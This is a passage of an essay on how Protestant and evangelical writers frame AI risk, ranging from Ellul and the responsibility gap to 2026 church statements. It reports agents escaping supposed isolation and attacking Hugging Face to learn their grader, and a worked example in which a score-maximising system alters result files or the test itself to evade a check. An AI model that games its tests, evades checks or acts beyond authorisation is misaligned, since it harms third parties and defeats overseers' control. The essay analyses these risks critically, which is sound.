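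This leaves more room for misalignment than Noble's argument does. A trainee can learn something its teacher never meant to teach, and a sheep can wander off from a careful shepherd. The shepherd is still responsible for the flock, so the comparison doesn't shift responsibility to the machine. But it may be too comforting, because shepherds are much cleverer than sheep, and engineers may not keep that advantage over the systems they train.

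A defender of the tool framing could fairly object to the word "trainee", since a human trainee who cheats a customer deserves some of the blame. The word could lead engineers to blame the system for a bad result, even though they choose its training data, rewards and release date. The word "shepherd" avoids this problem.

### Ellul and technique without a director

Jacques Ellul, a law professor and lay member of the French Reformed Church, gave a much darker account in *The Technological Society*, first published in French in 1954. He still influences Christians who write about AI. Noble has said that someone who reads enough of Ellul "might reject AI for the sake of telos" (purpose), though he added that the truth is more complicated.

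Ellul used "technique" to mean machinery and also the efficient methods that people adopt in every field, including policing and office work. According to the International Jacques Ellul Society's *Ellul and Technique*, he regarded it as a system so closely connected that a change to one element affects all the others.

Ellul's argument begins with harms that he attributes to technique itself rather than to how people use it. When a factory installs a more productive machine, some workers lose their jobs. Socialists blame capitalism, and capitalists reply that new jobs will appear in time. He observed that under either system the workers must learn another trade or move.

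Ellul then argued that nobody can foresee everything a technique will do. Farmers in Brazil cleared forests to grow sugar cane, which any agronomist of a century earlier would have called progress. The rivers became torrents and carried away the topsoil, and farming became impossible. Ellul denied that selfishness explained this. His other example was the insecticide DDT, which its promoters had said was harmless to warm-blooded animals. By 1951 researchers had noticed that it was poisonous when dissolved in fat, and calves that drank contaminated milk developed rickets.

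People could reduce such surprises by waiting, but Ellul thought they would not. Research is expensive, so whoever pays for it wants a return in money, prestige or military force, depending on the regime. As he put it, "there is never time to estimate all the repercussions". When the damage appears, people repair it with a newer technique, which has unforeseen effects of its own.

In Ellul's view, governments cannot direct the process either. A state that intervenes for moral or sentimental reasons achieves nothing or does harm, while effective intervention relies on political technique and so expands the system further.

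Meanwhile people lose their role in the work because they get tired, have feelings and make mistakes. Ellul described automatic pilots that by 1952 could take off and land certain supersonic aircraft, and he expected the "electronic brain" to attain intellectual powers beyond any human being's. He compared a person to a slug in a slot machine, which starts the mechanism but then takes no part in it. He concluded that human beings depend, even for their milk and bread, on "a power which is in no sense under his control".

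Ellul's theory explains how people could lose control of technology without any machine having a will or a goal. He often wrote as though technique wanted things, saying that it "demands" the most rapid application, but each step can be restated as people responding to costs and rivals. For example, a farmer who gives up an insecticide loses money to his neighbours, and a mother buying milk cannot test it for insecticide. Safety researchers would call this a structural risk.

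Ellul's theory therefore allows for misaligned systems indirectly. Suppose the furniture shop installs its complaint system quickly because a competitor has one. It then dismisses the clerks who used to read the complaints because they are slow, and when customers protest, it buys a second system to check the first. Soon nobody at the shop would notice that the first system was closing complaints without solving them. Ellul explains very well how a business gets into this position, but not why the system sends meaningless replies to get around the engineers' new rule. None of his examples, such as DDT getting into milk, involves a technology that works around a restriction.

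Ellul also overstated his case when he wrote that no obstacle can stop technique. The United States banned most uses of DDT in 1972, after a long public campaign. Ellul could have answered that other insecticides replaced it, so one technique had given way to another. But if every successful restraint counts as more technique, no evidence could show that people had regained control. Someone trying to make an AI system safer would also learn little from being told that the attempt was technique too.

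The reply about human choices is a strong objection to Ellul, and he supplied some of the evidence for it. He admitted that without the desire for money, prestige or force "there would be no technique". Particular people had those desires and signed the contracts. Someone decided to sell DDT before anyone knew what it did in milk. A defender of the tool framing can insist on identifying these people. But a disaster can result from many people's decisions even if none of them chose it, and a search for the culprit may find only people who each did something ordinary.

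### Principalities and powers

In Ephesians 6:12, Paul tells Christians that their struggle is not against flesh and blood but against "principalities" and "powers". Christians have usually taken these to be evil spirits. Some modern theologians, including the American Methodist Walter Wink, have connected them with institutions such as states and markets, which can dominate the people they should serve. A demon might work through a machine on the older reading, while the newer one would apply more naturally to the AI industry.

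Few Protestant writers have applied this language to AI at any length. The main influence on those who have is Paul Kingsnorth, an English novelist and former pagan who joined the Orthodox Church. Russell Moore interviewed him for evangelical listeners on The Russell Moore Show. The announcement of the interview describes Kingsnorth as seeing AI "not as invention, but as invocation" and raises the question of whether people have been summoning something they cannot control. It adds that the idea sounds insane until one realises that AI's makers "admit they don't fully understand" their own systems.

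A Protestant writer takes up Kingsnorth's idea more cautiously in Mere Orthodoxy's *AI and the Forces of Darkness*. The writer thinks nobody will learn whether demons lurk in the technology until the end of history, but says Kingsnorth has opened "a broader and I think better horizon" for thinking about AI. The essay also cites the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, who seems to the writer haunted by how powerful the technology is and how quickly it is advancing.

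Hinton's alarm and the engineers' ignorance are reasons for concern, but they are not evidence of demons. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone discovered how it worked. When engineers cannot explain what a system does, the most likely reason is that they trained it on enormous amounts of data instead of writing its rules by hand. That is also enough to explain how a system could become misaligned.

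The demonic reading is the most alarming of these views because its believers expect a machine to act against its makers' wishes. But they attribute the hostile purpose to a spirit, as Paul does in his warning about sacrifices to idols, and the natural remedies are prayer and refusing to use the machine. They would have no particular reason to examine how a system was trained. If the powers are understood as institutions, the reading is close to Ellul's and describes a harmful culture.

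The complaint about hidden human choices is strongest here. In a passage that the Mere Orthodoxy essay quotes, Kingsnorth writes, "The great mind is being built," without saying who is building it. The passage describes people's thoughts pouring into this mind without their knowledge or consent, but companies decided to collect those words, and their officers can testify about it under oath. The language of invocation makes it easy to focus on what was summoned and forget the sorcerer, who is responsible for summoning it even if he cannot send it back.

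Another post on TaxProf Blog draws on Herman Bavinck, a Dutch Reformed theologian who died in 1921. He held that technology is never neutral because it reflects "fallen human motives", including a proud wish for independence from God. The post still calls AI a cultural tool. Bavinck's account clearly places the fault with people, but it is less help with a system whose faults do not reflect anybody's motives.

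### What mainline Protestants fear

The mainline churches are the older and generally more liberal Protestant denominations in the United States, such as the Episcopal Church and the United Methodist Church. Their writers tend to ask who owns AI and who pays for it. In *What does AI reveal about creation and vocation?*, published in the mainline magazine The Christian Century, Uriah Kim (2026) accepts the description of the present as a "digital empire" in which powerful institutions repeat old patterns of extraction. (He is not the Walter Kim who leads the National Association of Evangelicals.) The Lutheran article *AI, Agency, and the Human Will* (2025) opens with the money, research and state power that have gone into reshaping the world to accommodate the next AI models. That is unusual treatment for a tool, which people normally choose to suit the job.

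Colton Bernasol makes a similar complaint in *The price of AI’s techno-religious promises* (The Christian Century, September 2026). He describes a seminary lecture where the speaker forgot to mute a chatbot's microphone, and the chatbot broke down when it picked up its own voice from the loudspeakers. While the lecturer struggled with it, an audience member explained that AI would let everybody become a manager. Bernasol was troubled by this remark rather than by the machine doing something nobody in the room wanted. He heard in the remark a fusion of religion, technology and capitalism in which workers are asked to be the sacrifice.

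These critics are trying to expose human choices, so they can hardly be accused of hiding them. But "capitalism" and "empire" are broad terms, and a reader may finish such an essay without knowing which company should do what. The danger they describe comes from systems that serve their owners too well, whereas a misaligned system would harm its owners too.

The Presbyterian Church (U.S.A.), which is separate from the Presbyterian Church in America and more liberal, helped start a series of meetings on AI after the release of ChatGPT. According to the Presbyterian Foundation, the first was in Seattle in 2024 and the second in Minneapolis in 2025. Also in 2025, the denomination's Office of Innovation said on the PC(USA) website that its priorities were Christian ethics, justice, access and equity in the use of AI.

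The third summit, on the theme "Human Agency", met in Nashville on 24–27 August 2026, with United Methodists as hosts and Presbyterians, Episcopalians and Lutherans as partners. UM News' *Summit probes the danger and benefits of AI* reports that 165 people attended and another 402 watched online. Chebon Kernell, who directs the United Methodists' Native American plan and is helping to lead resistance to AI in his church, told the summit that opposition to AI and its data centres was growing fast. Developers have been seeking Native land for these centres, partly because it has fewer regulations. The article's summary mentions a speaker, apparently Kernell, who said that "an AI takeover is not inevitable". He meant the spread of AI through society, not machines seizing control.

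People at the summit did hear about more technical dangers, in a session run by an organisation that barred reporters and would not let them name it. The summary that the organisers approved lists cyberattacks, help with biological weapons and chatbots that had contributed to real harm. It also mentions AI systems that "misjudge their own situation", and failures that seem to come less from ignorance than from "something resembling motivated reasoning". People engage in motivated reasoning when they argue towards the conclusion they want. A model doing something similar would have the information it needed for a correct answer but still steer towards another result. This is much closer to misalignment than anything in Kim or Bernasol, though two phrases in a summary are weak evidence of what the audience learned.

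Bishop Lanette Plambeck told the same summit that AI "does not bear moral responsibility for what I choose", and that it does not love or forgive. A Southern Baptist could have said the same. Mainline churches disagree with evangelicals less about what a machine is than about who profits from it.

At least one mainline writer fears the machine itself. In United Methodist Insight's *Taking Another Bite of the Forbidden Fruit*, the writer vows not to be "ruled by machines playing God" and warns that Christians could die if AI "gets away from" the people who created it. The writer thinks the church should focus on how people develop and use AI instead of arguing about whether women may preach and who sleeps with whom.

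## Evangelical responses to the rogue AI incidents of 2026

Until the summer of 2026, Christians who feared that AI might escape its makers' control were mostly arguing about the future. Between 11 and 13 July, hundreds of OpenAI's AI agents attacked another company without authorisation while OpenAI was testing their cybersecurity skills. Evangelicals who had long attributed harm from AI to wicked or careless users now had a case with no obvious wicked user, though many continued to talk about users.

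### The attack on Hugging Face

The victim was Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. It disclosed the attack on 16 July. Four days later OpenAI found that its own agents had probably carried it out, and it moved to contain them, according to its August 2026 *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*.

METR, a non-profit organisation that measures what AI systems can do, published an independent investigation on 26 August. It found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. According to METR, the agents seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the test was graded rather than to steal the answers.

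No person directed the agents towards Hugging Face, so this was not misuse. OpenAI wrongly believed the agents were isolated. That mistake explains how they could reach another company, but we need the idea of goal-directed behaviour to explain why hundreds of them attacked it. METR's finding about motive can be true as a description of that behaviour even if no agent felt any curiosity about its marks.

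The 2019 statement holds people responsible for "any actions" of an AI system in war. By the same principle, OpenAI is clearly responsible for what its agents did in July. But a Christian who knew only that principle would not have expected the attack.

### British Christians on an AI takeover

By September the argument had moved from one attack to human survival. A researcher at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, said the chance that AI could kill everyone within a decade was greater than ten per cent. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slower AI race in an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. In Britain, 70 members of both houses of Parliament asked the prime minister to adopt a bill on superintelligence and to seek an international ban on developing it.

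The British newspaper Evangelicals Now published *AI takeover*, a summary of Amodei's essay for a church readership, on 15 September. Amodei discussed biological weapons and cyberattacks but was most concerned about losing control of AI. He warned that within a year a swarm of agents, more capable than those in the July attack and about as misaligned, could hypothetically take over the whole internet and cause a financial catastrophe. The newspaper then asked several Christian scientists and ministers what they thought of such warnings.

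John Wyatt, a research scientist and member of the AI Christian Partnership, thought that talk of human extinction "seems overblown", but he had little doubt that powerful AI agents could do catastrophic damage to computer systems, "especially when in the hands of unscrupulous and evil-intentioned human beings". The word "especially" implies that some danger remains even without wicked users, so his statement allows for the July attack. A hasty reader could still conclude that the danger comes only from people misusing good software.

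Wyatt's distinction between extinction and catastrophic damage is also less comforting than it sounds. Hospitals keep their records on computers, and supermarkets use them to order food. If agents disabled enough of these systems, people would die, though probably not everyone. And the precautions are much the same in both cases. To prevent a swarm from wrecking the banks or causing extinction, people need to be able to notice what it is doing and stop it. Wyatt could think the Anthropic researcher badly wrong about the odds of extinction and still agree with him about which precautions to take now.

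David Watts, a biophysicist and materials scientist, was more dismissive, calling the belief that superintelligence is inevitable "a myth, based upon a materialist worldview". The materialist premise needs separate treatment because it concerns what minds are. He also argued that machines could completely replace humanity only through robots, which need electricity, whereas people lived without it for millennia.

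That is true of humanity as a species, but it is little help to people alive today. About a billion people were alive in 1800, before there were power stations. There are now more than eight billion, and they depend on electric pumps for water and on refrigeration for food and medicine. Watts allowed that losing electricity "would be significant for our present lifestyles", which understates the danger. His argument also assumes that people could still turn the power off, and it deals only with replacement. A biological weapon of the kind Amodei discussed could kill a great many people without any robots.

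Watts then imagined what superintelligent robots would be like if someone did build them. They would have learned humanity's know-how "and selfishness" from the internet, and would probably split into factions that destroyed one another. He offered this as a reason to doubt that machines would replace us, although a war among robots could still endanger people. Watts is the firmest sceptic in the article, yet he described how misalignment could happen. Nobody in his story wants selfish robots or tells them to fight, but they pick up selfishness from their training data and act on it anyway. Evangelicals would recognise this account, since the fault begins with human sin and passes into the machine. The 2019 signers said something similar about bias.

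David Wilkinson, an astrophysicist and minister who teaches at Durham University, said that "from the Tower of Babel onwards" people have used technology to win fame and fortune and to find security apart from God. He complained of hype from companies that want money to build a utopia and from politicians and journalists who fear Armageddon, and concluded that "we need to tread carefully". Mike Jackson, a Baptist minister who calls himself an "AI ethics translator", also compared AI to Babel. He thought the story offered hope, because it reminds readers that God's plans for humanity continue.

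Babel explains why an AI company might take foolish risks. It is less useful for understanding the July attack, in which an AI system did something its builders hadn't planned. Wilkinson's advice to tread carefully is sound, but he doesn't say who should follow it. A church member can hardly be careful about an experiment at OpenAI she has never heard of.

### Whether the companies' motives matter

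Gavin Merrifield, general secretary of Christians in Science, was suspicious of the warnings because they came from AI companies. He told Evangelicals Now that he was "a little cynical" about the companies becoming cautious just as their investments and proposed share prices looked shaky. He pointed out that people outside the companies had been asking for caution for years. He still accepted that AI "potentially endangers much", and he wanted Christians to ask whom a new technology benefits before accepting or rejecting it.

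Merrifield has a point about the incentives behind the warning, but they don't show that it is false. A chief executive who says that his product might overwhelm civilisation is also saying that it is extremely powerful, which investors may like to hear. A slowdown might also suit a company that is already ahead. Similarly, a tobacco company would have legal reasons for the timing of an announcement that cigarettes cause cancer, but the announcement would still be true.

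The evidence from July also depends less on the companies' honesty than Merrifield's remark might suggest, because Hugging Face reported the attack before OpenAI had traced it to its own agents, and METR investigated separately. Merrifield also observes that critics raised the same concerns earlier. If people with no shares to sell have been giving this warning for years, the executives' late conversion is very little evidence about the danger, whatever it shows about the executives.

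Russell Moore, who led the ERLC when it issued the 2019 statement, approached the subject from the other side that week in his Christianity Today column, *AI Tech Bros Seem Awful. They Might Be Telling Us the Truth* (Moore, 2026). He is still critical of the men he accused the year before of wanting to be gods, but in that earlier column he did not ask whether the threat from AI was real. According to the summary under the new headline, the heads of the leading AI companies "agree their systems are almost beyond human control", and readers are asked why no one cares.

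In that summary, the danger comes from the systems themselves. In his earlier columns, Moore usually gave readers a person or company to fear, such as an executive who wanted to live forever or a company selling artificial friends. A system "almost beyond human control" would be dangerous even in the hands of someone Moore admired. This is a considerable change from 2019, when he worried mainly about obedient machines.

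Evangelicals have good reason to separate a speaker's character from the truth of what he says. In the Gospel of John, the high priest Caiaphas cynically argues for having Jesus killed, saying it is better for one man to die than for the whole nation to perish (11:50). John comments that Caiaphas was prophesying without knowing it. An AI executive could likewise say something true about his systems from bad motives.

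Merrifield and Moore can both be right, because Merrifield was explaining why the executives had begun to speak, while Moore's headline is about whether to believe them. Merrifield's suspicion could even strengthen the warning. If the executives think first of their share price, one would not want them deciding whether a system is safe to switch on.

Moore's summary is unfair in one respect, its claim that no one cares. By then 70 British parliamentarians had signed a document expressing concern. Lifeway's survey found that American churchgoers also worry about AI, although it asked them only about AI's influence on Christianity.

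### A faster war

Some conservatives thought talk of rebellious machines was distracting people from a likelier disaster. Robert Maginnis made this case in *AI is arriving at the most dangerous possible moment* (2026), an opinion piece published in The Christian Post and the Washington Stand. He wrote it in the week the United States first acknowledged that it had put weapons in orbit, when Russia was still fighting in Ukraine and a conflict with Iran had depleted American missile stocks. He argued that the greatest near-term danger may be AI speeding up events in a world already close to a larger war, rather than "some science fiction scenario where machines turn against mankind."

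He argues that military AI leaves everyone less time to think. Commanders want it because it processes information and finds patterns faster than their staff can, and their opponents want it for the same reason. He observes that among nuclear powers, "a faster mistake is not necessarily a smaller one". He reports that American and Chinese security experts have proposed safeguards like those for nuclear weapons. These would protect nuclear command systems from interference by AI, keep people in charge of serious cyberattacks and set up a hotline for crises. Neither government had adopted them.

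This is a structural risk, which requires no wicked person or disobedient machine. Maginnis explains this kind of danger better than most evangelical writing on AI does, but he separates it too sharply from the scenario he calls science fiction. He worries about an ambiguous AI incident that leaves leaders only minutes to respond. If AI agents launched an attack that no government had ordered, it would be that kind of incident, because the victim would naturally suspect a foreign enemy. In July, OpenAI needed a week after the attack ended to find that its own agents were probably responsible. If the target had been a military network, a week might have been far too long. A disobedient AI could therefore create the danger Maginnis describes without turning against mankind, if its attack were mistaken for a Chinese one.

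### The pulpit and the National Association of Evangelicals in October

In October the Wall Street Journal columnist Tim Higgins wrote about AI as a subject of sermons, in a column that Mint republished. It begins with Joseph Hutchinson, the 74-year-old pastor of Gospel Light Baptist Church in Orangeburg, South Carolina. His congregation of about 150 had been asking him about AI, and he preached from the Book of Revelation and warned them that "AI wants to be God." He said that in roughly fifty years of preaching he had never heard as much anxiety about anything, including wars and the economy.

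"AI wants to be God" sounds like a claim that the machine has a will and a goal of its own, but the rest of what Higgins reports is milder. Hutchinson warned his congregation that AI is a power people could misuse, and he connected its use in surveillance with the events of Revelation. He hopes AI will find cures for diseases, and he agrees with President Trump that the United States should not slow down and let China get ahead.

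Hutchinson wants America to build AI sooner, which would be odd if he thought the machine itself was after God's throne. His position makes more sense if he meant the sentence to accuse the builders, or to warn people whom not to worship. So an alarming sermon about AI doesn't necessarily show that the preacher fears losing control of it. Hutchinson is troubled on behalf of "other people that aren't ready", and the way to help them is to convert them. He isn't frightened for himself, because he expects to be taken up to heaven before the worst happens.

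Higgins suggests that technologists brought some of this on themselves by talking about creating a mind in their own image, which may then rebel against them. Christians already know that story from Adam and Eve. The comparison is good for getting a congregation's attention, but Adam and Eve were guilty when they disobeyed, and evangelicals deny that a machine can be guilty. A pastor who used the story would have to explain that the comparison applies to the disobedience but not the guilt.

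The column also quotes Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, whose complaint resembles that of the evangelicals who write about idols. Altman was responding to a New York Times report that Anthropic had tried and failed to change the Vatican's view of whether AI could be conscious. He wrote that he was "very uncomfortable" with people ascribing "religious force" to AI models or surrendering their judgement to them, and thought it "a real safety issue". He is right that misplaced reverence is a safety problem, though he also had an obvious interest in embarrassing a rival.

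The National Association of Evangelicals issued a policy statement on AI that month, according to Higgins. Its president, Walter Kim, told him that the faith community was "having a moment" because AI raises questions for society and also "the larger question of what does it mean to be human?" This is the question evangelicals feel best prepared to answer, because they think Genesis has already answered it. But even certainty that only human beings bear God's image would not stop 700 agents or make a company's servers safer.

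Kim had put the point differently in his Wall Street Journal article, which TaxProf Blog posted on 12 July, while the attack on Hugging Face was under way and almost nobody knew about the attack. He wrote that aiming AI's opportunities at human flourishing requires a "pro-human worldview", which "won't emerge spontaneously". He is right that someone has to choose the aim, but AI systems also have to follow it, and the agents in July showed how that can fail. Even if OpenAI had held a deeply humane philosophy, its agents might still have gone looking for the scorer.

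The statement Kim signed in Rome in 2025 drew a red line against developing superintelligence until people agree that it is safe and controllable. The agents in the July 2026 attack were not superintelligent, and their makers still failed to contain them. That is evidence that the statement's condition had not been met, and it gives Kim a stronger argument for the red line than he had when he signed.

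Other American churches were slower to respond. The National Council of Churches, which brings together 37 denominations with about 30 million people, met in Philadelphia on 12–16 October. Its governing board approved four statements, on religious freedom, a plan to broadcast an execution, hardship in Cuba and voting rights. According to Episcopal News Service's *National Council of Churches adopts 4 statements on range of pressing issues* (2026), the gathering included a breakfast discussion of AI, with a longer meeting to follow early in 2027.

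### A moral exam for machines

One of the most direct religious responses to the July attack came from outside Protestantism. Gerrit W. Gong, an apostle of the Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints, spoke at an interfaith forum in Salt Lake City on 17 October. Church News' *Elder Gong proposes a new test for AI* (2026) reports that he called the attack a reminder of why AI models need a moral compass. He asked for new frameworks to limit AI when it shows traits like deceit, self-preservation and "a will to power".

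Evangelicals who call AI a tool would be wary of that last phrase, and they might object more strongly to the idea that a machine can have a moral compass. But Gong, unlike most of the evangelicals, saw the problem in how the systems behave. He worried that systems able to improve themselves might become better at reasoning while their moral grounding stayed incomplete.

Gong's remedy is a test called Humanity's First Exam, which would measure whether a model is trustworthy and guided by human values. The name plays on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 hard academic questions for AI models. Gong is also involved in the university consortium that grew out of the Rome summit's plan to grade how AI portrays religion. The consortium now has six members, including Baylor, a Baptist university in Texas, and its first studies found systematic religious bias.

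An exam could be useful against bias, because bias shows in the answers. It is a weaker safeguard against what happened in July, because a model might write an excellent essay on why it is wrong to break into other people's computers and then break into one while working on another task. If METR is right, the agents attacked a company largely to learn how someone was scoring them, so a test announced as a measure of their morals would also give such systems another scoring method to study.

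### The Alabama Baptist resolution

Messengers to the Alabama Baptist State Convention met in Trussville on 17–18 November and adopted a resolution "On artificial intelligence, human dignity and faithful stewardship". They made no changes to its text at the meeting, according to The Alabama Baptist's *Pastoral support, AI concerns among 4 resolutions* (2026). According to the newspaper's summary, the dangers are deception, job loss and reliance on chatbots, and the messengers urged oversight. The national convention had adopted nothing on AI in June.

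In much of the text, the drafters repeat familiar claims that God made human beings in his image and gave them a moral responsibility that "no machine can possess or confer", and that the deepest human needs are met in Christ, not in technology. They also combine the tool and idol framings in one sentence, which Yaffee (2026) quotes in full in *'No machine bears the image of God'*. They call AI "a tool to be exercised under the Lordship of Christ" and say people should neither fear it "as a competitor to God's sovereignty" nor trust it as a replacement for God or for human wisdom.

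The resolution's definition of AI is more unusual. It covers any machine-based system whose "content, predictions, recommendations, decisions, or actions" affect the real or virtual world, "by whatever name it may be called". Because of the last phrase, a company can't exempt its product by calling it an agent or an assistant. The ERLC's guide for churches had objected to calling AI products "agents". The Alabama messengers didn't use that term, but by including "actions" in the definition they accepted that these systems act.

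The Alabama resolution's definition of AI resembles one that the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development published in 2019 and Congress later put into federal law. In that version, an AI system makes predictions, recommendations or decisions "for a given set of human-defined objectives". The Alabama drafters left out this phrase, and may have done so only to keep the sentence short. Without it, the definition covers systems that pursue objectives no human defined, and it would also cover the agents that attacked Hugging Face.

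This is a problem for the sentence about tools. If AI includes systems that act on objectives nobody gave them, and all AI is a tool to be exercised, it is unclear who was exercising the agents in July. The messengers may have meant "tool" in the broad sense that covers everything people make, obedient or not. A better reading is that "to be exercised" is an instruction, meaning that AI *ought* to be a tool under human direction and under Christ, and that people have a duty to keep it one. The grammar allows this reading, and such a duty gives the messengers a reason for what they asked of politicians.

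In the clause about fear, the messengers wrote only that nobody should fear AI as God's competitor. Jeremiah told his readers not to fear idols because idols can do neither harm nor good, but the messengers could not have borrowed his reason, because they had just defined AI as something whose actions influence the real world. Someone can accept their clause and still fear the harm AI might do, just as people who do not think a tornado competes with God still take shelter from one.

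The Alabama messengers were most specific about the pace of development. They urged elected leaders, "in accord with the developers of these technologies", to be open, wise and patient enough that AI does not develop faster than people can "understand, test, and govern" it. This standard is harder to meet than the 2023 national resolution's call for the utmost care. It implies that a system may arrive too soon even if its makers have good intentions and its customers are decent. The messengers' position is also closer to that of Amodei, who called for a slower pace, than to that of Hutchinson, who does not want America to slow down while China is racing.

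The clause has no threshold at which development should stop and no guidance for leaders if the developers refuse to be patient. The phrase "in accord with" could even mean that the developers must agree first. The messengers' reasons for understanding, testing and governing AI were the common good, truth and the dignity of work. Those are good reasons, but they might lead a legislator to think of fake videos and job losses before a system that nobody could stop.

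The messengers also commended Alabama's governor, attorney general and legislature for protecting children and vulnerable people, and urged officials doing this work to consult Baptist pastors, parents and theologians. These groups are sensible people to ask about teenagers' use of chatbots, but officials would also need to consult engineers about testing. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July were being tested at the time. A government that requires companies to test dangerous systems before release, as the resolution would encourage, also has to make sure that the companies can contain those systems during the test.

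## Whether a machine without moral agency can be misaligned

The reasoning that turns every AI danger into human misuse takes four steps:

1. Machines are not moral agents.
2. Only moral agents can be responsible for a harm.
3. So human beings are responsible for every harm that AI does.
4. So every harm that AI does is human misuse.

Southern Baptists have affirmed something close to the first three statements. None of their documents on AI contains the fourth, but it is easy to infer, and anyone who infers it has no reason to worry about a system that nobody is misusing.

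### Responsibility without misuse

Suppose a father leaves the medicine cabinet unlocked, and his two-year-old daughter, looking for sweets, eats the tablets. The father is responsible, even though he didn't want her to eat them and the goal that led to the harm was hers. She is too young to blame. So one person can be responsible for a harm that came from someone else's goal, and an engineer could be responsible in the same way for what a machine does.

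The conclusion that people misuse AI whenever it does harm would be true, more or less by definition, if "misuse" covered carelessness as well as bad intentions. In that sense, the father also misused his cabinet, but telling him so would not help him decide whether to become kinder or buy a lock.

The claim that people are responsible for every AI harm also needs more support than the first two statements give it. Even if machines cannot be responsible for a harm, it doesn't follow that a human being is, since nobody may be responsible, as with most landslides. The claim requires a further premise that somebody is always responsible for what AI does, which some philosophers deny.

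A chess program isn't morally responsible for anything, but it selects moves because they lead to checkmate. People sometimes argue that a machine is not an agent, so it cannot have goals, and any goal it serves must therefore be a person's. This argument first uses "agent" to mean something morally responsible, then to mean something that pursues goals.

### A system that maximises its score

Suppose engineers ask an AI system to write a program, and an automatic test awards one point if the program works and none if it doesn't. The system can also change the file that records the result. Honest work earns the point 60% of the time, while altering the file earns it 95% of the time.

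An action's expected score is the sum of its possible scores, each multiplied by its probability. This is 0.60 × 1 + 0.40 × 0 = 0.60 for honest work and 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 0 = 0.95 for altering the file. A procedure that picks the action with the highest expected score will alter the file. A spreadsheet could carry out this procedure, and nothing in the calculation represents malice, desire or a will.

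The engineers then add a check that catches half of all alterations and gives each one it catches a score of minus one. Altering the file now has an expected score of 0.5 × 0.95 − 0.5 × 1, or −0.025, so the procedure selects honest work again. But suppose the system could also change the test so that it accepts faulty programs. The check catches this only 5% of the time, and when the check misses it, the change works 80% of the time. Its expected score is 0.95 × 0.80 − 0.05 × 1, or 0.71, which is higher than the score for honest work. An observer might call this choice cunning, but the procedure made it only by comparing three expected scores.

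Real AI systems seldom do this sum explicitly. Training strengthens whatever patterns in the system led to high scores, so if altering the file earned more points over thousands of attempts, the system would do it more often. The result is less predictable than the sum suggests, because training can also strengthen patterns that only happened to accompany high scores.

The engineers are responsible for the altered file, since they wrote the test and left the file open to changes. But they didn't tell the system to cheat, and they would be annoyed to find that it had. The system is therefore misaligned, and evangelicals can accept this without calling it a moral agent.

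### Agents that nobody could blame

Philosophers had separated action from responsibility long before the evangelical statements. In *On the Morality of Artificial Agents*, Floridi and Sanders (2004) proposed testing whether a system is an agent by whether it responds to its surroundings, can change its own state without outside stimulus, and can change the rules by which it does so. The furniture shop's complaint system would pass if it answered messages, sent reminders overnight, and adjusted its methods as it learned which replies closed complaints.

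Whether something passes depends on the features an observer chooses to consider, which they call the level of abstraction. They also define good and evil for such agents by a threshold. If the shop decided that its system must never refuse a valid claim, the system would be good while it kept to that limit and evil once it broke it. In their terms it would be a moral agent even without free will, mental states or responsibility. They accept that this makes it possible for machines to be moral agents, and they include animals and organisations too.

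Evangelicals would reject that use of "moral agent", with some reason, because most people associate the phrase with blame. *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) notes that several writers use "artificial moral agent" in a less demanding sense, borrowed from software engineering, that raises no questions of rights or responsibility. The ERLC's explainer used the phrase in much this way for self-driving cars. But one can drop the word "moral" and keep Floridi and Sanders's useful point that people can judge a system's behaviour harmful without deciding whether the system could be blamed.

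Computer scientists had a different worry about the proposal. *Ethics of Designing Artificial Agents* (2008) asks whether a system that changes its own programming could become so autonomous that its designer is no longer responsible for it. The 2019 signers would hold the designer responsible, but the designer would still not know what the altered program will do.

Some secular philosophers also deny that machines are moral agents. Véliz, in *Moral zombies*, argues that algorithms can be neither autonomous nor accountable, mainly because they cannot feel anything and so lack moral understanding. She compares them to the zombies of philosophy, imaginary creatures that behave exactly as we do but have no experiences. Such a zombie could do the same harm as a person, so its lack of experiences would be no reason to take fewer precautions against it.

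Sarma (2026), in *Agency and Architectural Limits*, goes further and treats the lack of agency as a cause of bad behaviour. On this account, a genuine agent has some limits that it will not trade for anything, and it stops when it is about to cross one. An honest programmer doesn't alter the file, even if doing so would give a score of 95% instead of 60%. But engineers who train a language model on people's preferences have to combine accuracy, politeness, safety and other goals into one number, so other gains can outweigh even a severe penalty for cheating. Sarma concludes that these systems are instruments, however sophisticated, and that their flattery and invented facts are "not accidents" but predictable results of how they work.

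If Sarma is right, someone who believes that AI lacks moral agency should expect more trouble from it when nobody means any harm. But the proof is too strong because it assumes that maximising an objective determines everything such a system does. A system produced by optimisation may not maximise anything. It may instead have learned to refuse certain requests, and engineers have to find out by experiment whether it will keep refusing under pressure.

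### The responsibility gap

Matthias (2004) argued in *The responsibility gap* that sometimes nobody is responsible for what a machine does. He began with ordinary products. A man who burns down his house with a candle that works normally is responsible, because he knew what candles do. If the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible. In both cases, whoever had control is responsible, and people have control only if they know the relevant facts and can choose what to do about them.

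Machines that keep learning after they are sold upset this arrangement. Matthias imagined a more advanced version of AIBO, Sony's robot dog, that tries out different ways of walking. It learns that galloping saves its battery, and while galloping round the flat it runs into a small child. The manufacturer didn't program the gallop, and the parents had no reason to expect it. In another case, a lift that adapts to the traffic in an office building leaves an executive waiting for half an hour on the 34th floor, and he misses an important meeting. Matthias argued that such errors are unavoidable because these machines learn by trial and error while people are using them.

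He concluded that society must either give up such machines, which he thought unrealistic, or face cases in which nobody has enough control to be justly responsible. The 2019 signers deny such a gap, holding in Article 3 that people cannot cede their accountability to any AI. On their view, Sony or the parents would still be responsible for the child's injury.

Matthias was right that nobody could have predicted that particular gallop. But Sony would have had full control over whether to sell households with children a robot that experiments with its own movements. In a footnote, Matthias allowed that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling adaptive lifts without properly advertising their dangers, but he called this "a different point". That point matters most for a company deciding whether to release an AI system. A responsibility gap remains only where the harm was of a *kind*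 that nobody could reasonably have expected.

Later writers disagree about how serious the gap is. *The Accountability Horizon* (2026) uses "fatalists" for those who think nobody can close it and "deflationists" for those who think existing institutions can cope. Others try to repair responsibility. Tigard emphasises the duty to put things right in future, and Goetze argues that designers can be vicariously responsible for something they did not do, because they are so closely connected to it. Parents take this kind of responsibility when they apologise for a window their child has broken. Goetze's idea is close to Article 3.

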